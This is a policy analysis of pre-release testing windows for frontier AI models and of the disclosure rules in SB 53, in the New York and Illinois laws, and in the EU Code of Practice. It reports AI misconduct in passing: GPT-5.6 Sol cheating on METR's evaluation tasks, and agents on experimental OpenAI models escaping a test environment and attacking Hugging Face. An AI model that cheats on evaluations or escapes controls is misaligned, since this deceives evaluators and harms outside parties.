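| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | 9 April 2026 | April 2026 | Two checkpoints, slightly different from the released model | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | – | – | 26 June 2026 (preview) | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |

Most of the testing windows for a single named evaluator are short. METR had about five business days with o1-preview and with GPT-4.5, and the UK institute had at most five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only METR's window for GPT-5 reaches the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and only if METR kept its access until the launch.

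OpenAI's testing programme for GPT-4o ran from early March to late June, but only about the first ten weeks came before release. The remaining six weeks or so came after the launch and should not be counted as pre-release testing. Ten weeks makes GPT-4o look like an exception, but OpenAI did not state how much of that time any one tester had.

Claude Opus 4.6 is at the short end of the range. Apollo Research, which declined to give a formal assessment of the model, received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and a second on Monday 26 January. That left at most eight business days before the launch on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter. The UK institute had three working days, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had "a one-week window".

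CAISI had also had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic said included at least two to three days of red teaming. Developers rarely publish something close to both the access window and part of the working time. The red teaming could have taken less than half of the window.

### Whether the windows are shrinking

METR's access to OpenAI's models before release rose from about five business days for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to about 15 for o3 and 20 for GPT-5, then fell to 11 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the table does not show a steady decline. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest update to a model METR already knew, so a shorter evaluation was reasonable.

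The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from six business days for Opus 4.5 to three for Opus 4.6. Two releases are too few to show a trend, and the institute may have needed less time for the second model or had more people working on it.

The decline looks much steeper if the comparison starts with GPT-4, for which the Financial Times reported about six months of testing. According to OpenAI's card for that model, as quoted by miclchen, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. These experts quite possibly had far longer than later testers, but OpenAI did not state how long they had access, so the card does not confirm the six-month figure.

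There is better evidence for a shift in mid-2026, but it comes from interviews. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some testers reported getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name these testers or the models, and it gave no dates. The report deserves weight because the testers know their own schedules and have reason not to complain in public. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so that "you have to stay on their good side". But readers cannot tell from the article how many testers lost time, or how much.

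### What is missing

Most outside testing still has no published dates. In the severe-risks section of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported work by five named outside organisations: SecureBio, CAISI, the UK institute, Apollo Research and Irregular, a security company. It gave dates only for SecureBio's work.

Evaluators do not always publish when or how long they tested a model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described the versions and documents it received but not when it received them or how long it worked. Seven months earlier, it had published a day-by-day log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement both times, so such an agreement does not in itself stop an evaluator from publishing dates.

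The main difficulty in evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol was its cheating, which disclosing dates would not have resolved. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

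The published testing periods are not a fair sample. Of the 13 releases in miclchen's compilation, eight are OpenAI's, four are Anthropic's and one is Google's. Google's entry, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, is only "a number of weeks". miclchen included only models with a published duration, exact or approximate, and left out the many that had outside testing of unknown length.

The direction of this bias is unclear. Developers have more reason to publish a long testing window than an embarrassingly short one, which would make the true average shorter than the published one. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published some very short windows, and they may be more open than their competitors. METR's list of 15 reports is similarly narrow. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, and all 12 concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

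Developers almost never date the testing done by their own staff, although it makes up most of the work. Readers can sometimes narrow down the dates from clues. OpenAI wrote in its post *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test its safeguards, and that it was "performing a new wave of red-teaming". Two days later it released the model, and in the system card it described new rounds of automated red teaming as complete. If both statements were up to date, that work ended at most two days before the launch.

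A test's name can also help date it. OpenAI built a private benchmark for Astra from 20 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and labelled it "June–August 2026". If the label refers to when the flaws became public, OpenAI must have run the complete test between the start of August and 1 September, when it published the results.

Working out testing time this way is slow and yields only rough limits. OpenAI could easily have been more exact. In the same post, it said it restarted a large training run on 28 August, but it gave no start or end date for any of its safety tests.

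### Shared and limited access

The length of a testing window is also a poor measure of how much an evaluator could do with the model each day. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, with a rate limit on how much they can use it in a given period, and that they soon reach the limit and cannot run large or thorough evaluations before launch. Apollo Research had already faced a similar constraint in 2025, when it had only rate-limited access to GPT-5's internal reasoning.

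Sharing a connection can reduce the number of test runs each evaluator gets as much as a short window does. If a connection allows r runs a day and k evaluators share it equally for d days, each gets rd/k runs. At 600 runs a day, one evaluator with sole use for 20 business days could make 12,000 runs. Four evaluators sharing it for five days would get 750 each, a sixteenth as many, with the shorter window and the sharing each accounting for a factor of four. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, theirs would be four times as large.

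Money limits the work too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy details of the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, so an extra week of access would not help much.

Chan considered short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all "downstream" of developers taking part voluntarily. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, questioned the focus on the weeks before a launch. He argued that a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal testing, so release was no longer the important barrier. Some evaluators now want outside testing during training. If developers agree, counting days back from the release date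 will miss some of the most important testing.

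## What California and other US law requires developers to publish

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report on each new model by the day they release it. The requirement comes from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Developers must give the release date, but they do not have to say when they tested the model, how long the tests lasted or which checkpoint they used. The New York and Illinois laws, which follow SB 53 closely, appear not to require these three details either.

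### The transparency report, item by item

Section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code requires every frontier developer to include seven items in the report, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must add four summaries.

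| Clause | Required content | What it reveals about testing time |
|---|---|---|
| (c)(1)(A) and (B) | The developer's website and a way to contact the developer | Nothing |
| (c)(1)(C) | The model's release date | The latest day on which pre-release testing could have ended |
| (c)(1)(D) and (E) | The languages and kinds of output the model supports | Nothing |
| (c)(1)(F) and (G) | Intended uses, and general restrictions on use | Nothing |
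| (c)(2)(A) | Large developers only: a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their own framework | Which risks they assessed, but not when |
| (c)(2)(B) | Large developers only: a summary of the results | What they found, but not on which checkpoint |
| (c)(2)(C) | Large developers only: a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators took part | Perhaps roughly how long outside testing lasted |
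| (c)(2)(D) | Large developers only: a summary of other steps they took under the framework | Nothing, unless the framework deals with testing time |

The release date is the only date on the list, and readers already know it from the launch announcement.

The summaries cover only catastrophic risk. The legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A developer can therefore leave out other tests, such as those of factual accuracy, regardless of how long they took.

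Clause (c)(2)(A) refers to risks "from the frontier model", but a summary of tests on an earlier checkpoint would also fit it. Such tests are evidence about the final model, and developers routinely use them that way. For example, a summary of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 would fit the clause even without OpenAI's warning that the checkpoints differed slightly from the released model.

The rule on timing is much firmer. A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model, which means letting anyone outside the company use it, copy it, change it or build it into other software. Calling a release experimental does not avoid this requirement. Giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can send METR a checkpoint without publishing anything. This exception is very unlikely to cover a launch to every free user,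 like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a three-week wait for the model card would now be a violation if the model was above the compute threshold.

That threshold also removes the argument OpenAI made for GPT-4.1, that the company had better models. Outsiders may still be unable to check how much computing power a developer used. The legislature seems to have foreseen this, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027 and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

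### Whether "extent" covers time

Only clause (c)(2)(C), on "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", might already require developers to publish testing times. In ordinary English, an evaluator who had a model for three days was involved to a lesser extent than one who had it for four weeks. The legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. It also found that not all developers' voluntary reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and a list of evaluators' names alone would do little to improve that reporting.

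The arguments against reading the clause on evaluators to require dates or duration are stronger. The legislature asked for dates elsewhere. Developers must give the model's release date, and the state's form for reporting serious incidents must include the date of the incident. A court would probably notice that the clause on evaluators has no such requirement. The clause also calls only for a summary, and "extent" could just as well mean the number of evaluators, their level of access or the range of risks they examined. A developer could truthfully write that two outside groups had tested the model for biological and cyber risks, and it would have a good case that this was enough. Another clause encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice, which suggests that the legislature meant the list as a minimum.

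The clause probably does not require developers to disclose how long testing lasted. The Attorney General might still use it in an extreme case, such as against a developer that presented an outside evaluation as a major part of its assessment when the evaluator had access to the model for only an afternoon.

Even under the generous reading, a developer would have to publish only a length of time, such as "three weeks", without start or end dates. The disclosure would not have to cover the checkpoint or the developer's own tests.

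### How the other clauses would affect a published date

Developers must also publish a report when they release a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. The act does not define the phrase, but each large developer must explain how it applies it in its frontier AI framework, the published policy on how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no separate criterion for California. For models under EU law, OpenAI commits to updating its report if it has reason to think its earlier judgement of the risk no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do. Neither the act's requirement nor OpenAI's commitment covers changes to a new model between its last test and its launch, and the single report published at launch need not mention them.

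A developer can put the required items in its system card instead of a separate document. This avoids duplication, and most developers were already writing system cards, but the card can change after launch. Developers must publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, but the act does not require the same for transparency reports. Google replaced its Gemini 2.5 Pro card with a longer one containing different scores, and the act would not have required it to keep a log of the changes.

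Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. At present, a developer can leave out testing dates without giving a reason or keeping any record. If the legislature made dates compulsory, a developer might well argue that they reveal its development schedule and redact them, but it would have to disclose that it had done so.

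The ban on false statements already applies to dates that developers publish by choice. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A company that claimed four weeks of biological-weapons testing when it had done one would violate the ban. The act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would presumably cover both OpenAI's "15 days" and METR's "three weeks" for the same evaluation of o3. Awkwardly, the ban creates some legal risk for a developer that publishes a date but none for one that leaves it out.

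A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report, makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company in this group. Smaller frontier developers have the seven basic duties, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can report suspected violations to him, and the act protects them from retaliation. But cutting testing from six weeks to four days is not necessarily a violation. This part of the act would protect an employee who reported such a cut only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken some other duty or created a specific and substantial danger to the public.

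### Making testing time binding through a framework

Commitments on testing time could become enforceable without any amendment to the law, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they write. If a company promised in its framework to give outside evaluators 20 business days and to publish the dates, California could fine it for breaking that promise.

OpenAI has made no such promise. In its framework, it commits to running a suite of evaluations before deployment but sets no minimum length for them. It says it "may" seek input from outside experts. It also commits to documenting the results in a transparency report and to publishing details in system cards or similar documents at launch, but does not mention dates, duration or the version tested.

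Companies have little reason to go further, because a precise promise exposes a developer to fines that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. The promise also might not last, since a developer can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Under that wording, a company could drop a six-week testing period, launch a model the next day and tell the public three weeks later.

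No state agency can add testing dates to the transparency report unless the legislature amends the act. The Department of Technology's recommendations concern who the act covers, and the regulations the act provides for concern incident reports.

### The audits that California left out

Earlier proposals included third-party audits, but the final law does not, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An auditor with access to a company's internal records could establish when the tests ran, even if the public could not.

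*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the governor's expert group, based its recommendations on "trust but verify" and called for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The California report concluded that transparency alone was not enough, and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the available evidence. In SB 53, the legislature kept the transparency but reduced the verification to a sentence about the extent of evaluators' involvement.

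Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group was arguing against SB 53 as a national model, but its concern is reasonable for testing time. Developers need not report how long an evaluation took, so the state is unlikely to discover from their reports that one was rushed.

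### Complaints about OpenAI's releases

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public complaint about five weeks after the law took effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, which the Midas Project said should have triggered special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

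OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk accompanied long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

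This case shows how much depends on the wording a developer chooses. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and follow it. If testing time became a legal requirement through such plans, companies and critics would probably argue in the same way over what counts as a day of testing.

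OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four categories of danger, in May 2026. It describes three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. In September, the Midas Project made a second complaint, alleging at least three violations, in the releases of the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found that the system cards for these releases did not mention the tiers and had no sections corresponding to the four categories.

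OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI's answer does not fully address the complaint. OpenAI states in the newer document that this is its framework for the purposes of California law, and section 22757.12(c)(2) requires a developer to summarise the assessments it makes under that framework. OpenAI should therefore have summarised the result if it assessed Astra for loss of control, and it may have broken the framework if it made no such assessment.

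The claim that OpenAI had to publish a tier for each danger is weaker. OpenAI committed to using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It could also point to related evidence under other names, such as its report in the Astra safety overview that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned actions such as circumventing controls. The Attorney General, and perhaps a court, would have to decide whether this amounts to a summary of a loss-of-control assessment.

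As Fortune reported them, neither complaint was about a late report. OpenAI published its card for the GPT-5.6 preview on the day the preview began and had the Astra card ready for launch. This is some improvement on spring 2025, though two complaints about one company don't show how the whole industry behaves. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had listed four dangers in a binding document, which outsiders could compare with the system cards. It could not have made a similar complaint about how long OpenAI tested Astra, because OpenAI had promised nothing about the length of testing.

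### The Hugging Face attack and the state's response

The most serious test of the law involved a model that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

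SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report because it had not deployed the models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but three of the four kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

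OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and on 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin does not list testing dates among the requests.

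The proposal would nevertheless make the testing period matter legally for the first time. If a monitoring duty applied while a model was being evaluated, developers would have reason to record when each evaluation started and ended, though they would not have to publish those records.

What California learns about models before release is currently confidential. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They file these summaries through the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the act exempts them from public-records requests. A developer could include the dates of its internal tests in these filings without the public seeing them.

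Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. In late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena and continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

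Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company has also been accused of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of incidents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it was working on the problem and that the suit targeted something "every major AI lab" faced. The allegations remain unproven.

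If the figure of 80 is right, the public learned something important about OpenAI's testing from a lawsuit, ten months after a transparency law took effect. The case also complicates the argument for longer tests, because Bonta claims that the testing itself put outsiders at risk. A longer test in a badly sealed environment would expose them for longer.

Four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also relied on the unfair competition law and asked for an injunction. Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties, but the act leaves duties under other laws in place. Such suits could make testing records public, though slowly.

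On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. They call the law a "critical first step" and say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

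Some count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. Frameworks may be the most practical place to address testing time, because anything specific that a large developer puts in its framework becomes binding. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, it could require testing dates, which are among the easiest evidence for developers to provide.

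### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same required contents for the transparency report as California's law, including the release date and the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also describes the two states' reports as identical. New York therefore does not require developers to publish testing dates, duration or the checkpoint tested either. Its officials, who will have a dedicated office within the state's Department of Financial Services, will face the same question about what "extent" means.

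New York also dropped an audit requirement from its bill. According to MultiState, the bill as first introduced would have made large developers hire third-party auditors to check their compliance and report to the state's attorney general each year.

Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes transparency reports with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, but does not mention testing dates, duration or version.

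Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law also sets rules for auditors' access to information and for publishing the results. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the audit requirement begins a year later, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

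Illinois's audit requirement could make auditors the first outsiders with both a right to see a developer's test records and a duty to report on them. Audits are a good way to verify testing dates, but Illinois does not require developers to state any. An auditor's task is to check compliance, so if a developer has made no commitments about testing time, the auditor has nothing to check on that subject. Because the audits are annual, an auditor might also review a rushed evaluation many months after the model's launch.

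### Federal proposals

Congress has passed no equivalent of SB 53, and the executive order of June 2026 only sets up voluntary early access for the government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of agreement among the states on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three laws. A federal law that copied this approach would probably leave the same gap in the disclosure of testing duration and evaluation dates.

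OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* identifies the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a condition on government purchasing. That list does not include testing dates. The Institute's main criticism is that these requirements depend on things that do not yet exist, such as agreed methods for measuring loss of control and a body of certified assessors.

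Developers can already record when they start testing a model's ability to escape control, even though regulators may need years to agree on how to measure it. Congress could therefore require start dates, end dates and checkpoint identifiers while the rest of the system is still being developed.

A federal law could also leave the public with less information than it has now. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, that is, where Congress has displaced state rules on the subject. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if pre-emption took effect before the federal evaluation system was ready, there would be no working state or federal rules in the meantime. Developers might then not have to publish even a release date.

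## What the EU Code of Practice requires, and who gets to see it

The European Union has gone further than California, New York or Illinois in specifying how much time testers should have. Its code of practice for advanced AI models lists 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, and companies that sign the code must describe the resources they gave their testers. But they send this description to a regulator, and the public will probably never see it.

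The code came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Only the safety and security chapter covers testing for dangerous abilities. It applies to models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the developers of these models.

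### The 20-business-day example

In Appendix 3.4 of that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list what a signatory must give the teams that evaluate its models: access to the model, information about it, time, and enough computing power, staff and engineering help. The time must be enough to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. The drafters give a period of at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. Appendix 3.5 extends the same promise to independent external evaluators. (It also mentions 20 business days as the time a public call for evaluators might stay open, which is a separate matter.)

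The 20 days is an example, not a minimum, so a developer might well justify nine days for repeating a familiar test. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. Allowing 20 days doesn't guarantee compliance either. Under Measure 8.1, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, a company is presumed to comply if it takes certain steps, but the Code gives no such assurance about testing time.

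Still, a developer that allowed much less than 20 days would need a good explanation. Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of its key decisions about risk assessment so that it can show the AI Office, on request, that it followed the code.

Anyone copying the figure into another rule will have to settle some points that the drafters left open. The tasks they list describe working time, and a team can design a test before it has the model, so ten days of preparation followed by ten days of access might count as 20. The drafters also tied the period to the particular risk and method, so a developer could test for several risks in the same four weeks. Every signatory has to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

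The 20 days don't have to fall just before launch either. A developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, but it can reuse earlier parts that are "still appropriate", which could include four weeks of testing on an early checkpoint. Signatories must also run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, such as automated tests at set stages of training, but Appendix 3.4 does not apply to these lighter evaluations.

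Most published testing windows for outside evaluators are much shorter than 20 business days. This does not prove that anyone broke the code, because several of these windows predate it and a developer may have had a good reason for a shorter test.

### Testing time in the Model Report

Signatories tell the AI Office about their tests in a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.3(1)(g) requires this report to include "a description of the access and other resources provided" to internal evaluation teams and external evaluators, but it does not mention time.

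Time probably counts as one of the resources. The measure refers to Appendix 3.4, which has "adequate resources" in its heading and time in its list. Appendix 3.5 is more explicit, since it requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate "access, information, time, and other resources". A developer could object that Measure 8.2 omits time from its list of resources for the people responsible for managing risk, which includes staff, money, information and computing power. However, that list covers a different group of people, and under the code's glossary such a list is only a minimum.

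The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how lawyers might decide whether time counts as a resource under Measure 7.3. It gives a detailed reading of Commitment 8, which includes Measure 8.2, based on the ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose of the commitment. The same methods favour counting time as a resource under Measure 7.3. The AI Office could hardly judge whether testers had adequate time if the developer did not have to disclose how much they had.

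Even so, a developer could write that its external evaluators had three weeks without saying when. Elsewhere, the code requires a serious incident report to give the incident's start and end dates, or the best available estimates, and an updated Model Report to give the date of the change. A developer could reasonably argue that the drafters would have asked for testing dates too if they had wanted them. The code also lets developers report in less detail when the risk is lower, and makes allowances for small companies.

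The code is vaguer still about which checkpoint the testers had. Measure 7.1(3) requires a description of the model versions that are or will be on the market or in use, including how their risks and safeguards differ. This covers the released model, which may differ from the one tested. Measure 7.3(1)(e) comes closer to identifying the tested checkpoint, because developers must explain how they ran each evaluation and how the scores compare "across the model versions". A developer can't make that comparison without stating which version got which score. But the glossary's examples of versions are models with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, so it is unclear whether a checkpoint saved three weeks before launch counts as a version.

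In a Model Report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, OpenAI could have described the released model under Measure 7.1 and METR's two weeks of work under Measure 7.3. Neither entry would have shown that METR collected its main results in only part of that time.

The AI Office might instead have learned the testing time from METR. Measure 7.4 requires developers to include any available reports from their external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and METR published a day-by-day log of that evaluation. A developer may also arrange for evaluators to describe their access and resources to the AI Office directly, in which case the office hears about the testing time from people who don't have to defend the launch.

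The AI Office can also ask signatories for their testing dates. Measure 10.1 requires them to have a detailed description of their evaluations ready for the Office and to keep it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The measure does not list testing dates, but a signatory that could not supply them would look careless.

### Who reads the report, and when

The AI Office receives the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact it only where national security law requires, and the AI Act obliges the office to protect confidential information in it. The code does not set aside time for the office to read the report before launch or require the office to approve it, so the office might not learn until launch day that a developer had tested a model for four days.

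The AI Office might also learn this later, because a developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, and must cover any material changes in the wider risks from AI. The developer can leave the description of the testers' resources until the full report.

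That allowance is generous compared with the delays disputed in 2025. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which critics attacked as late, appeared 16 business days after the launch.

The public gets much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but Measure 10.2 does not list the testers' time or resources among its required contents.

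Testing time arguably belongs in the summary. A reassuring result after four days of testing is weaker evidence than the same result after four weeks, so outsiders need to know the duration to assess the risk. But the developer is the first to decide what is necessary, and it can easily decide that including the duration in the AI Office's copy is enough.

Outside evaluators can make some information public themselves. Under Measure 7.4, they keep control over publishing their findings, subject to any confidentiality agreement they have signed. Measure 3.5 requires developers, after launch, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer normally cannot delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The findings could tell the public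 a lot about the model, but the evaluators would not necessarily know how long the developer had tested it before launch.

The rules on updates are stricter than California's. If a developer deliberately changes a released model in a way that undermines its earlier case for safety, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the Model Report before it releases the change. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number and a log of what changed and why, and the developer must get the update to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval. The public has no right to see the log, but a regulator could use it to tell later results from those that informed the launch, which readers of Google's revised cards could not do.

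### Models that can skip outside testing

A developer can avoid several of these duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must meet three conditions for each risk:

- it does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
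- it knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to use an external evaluator, publish a summary, or send updates every six months. It still has to send the AI Office a Model Report, in which it justifies the comparison.

This is a sensible way to treat small updates, and it resembles METR's approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It would also have required OpenAI to make its argument about GPT-4.1 more formally, by comparing benchmark scores, risk scenarios and safeguards for a regulator instead of relying only on having a better model.

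The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model normally qualifies only after a full risk assessment, but the Code exempts any model that was on the market before the chapter was published, provided the developer knows that model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Under that wording, GPT-4.1 could apparently serve as a safe reference model itself, although OpenAI never published a system card for it.

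The exemption also means that if a developer publishes no summary for a new model, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was exempt, the developer thought a summary unnecessary, or the developer broke the code.

### Legal standing and signatories

The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The obligations come from the Act, and Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of meeting them. A signatory that gave its testers too little time would weaken its claim to comply, but the AI Office would presumably still have to show a breach of the Act before fining it.

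The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on testing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, so the list doesn't reliably show how many of the smaller companies have accepted those rules.

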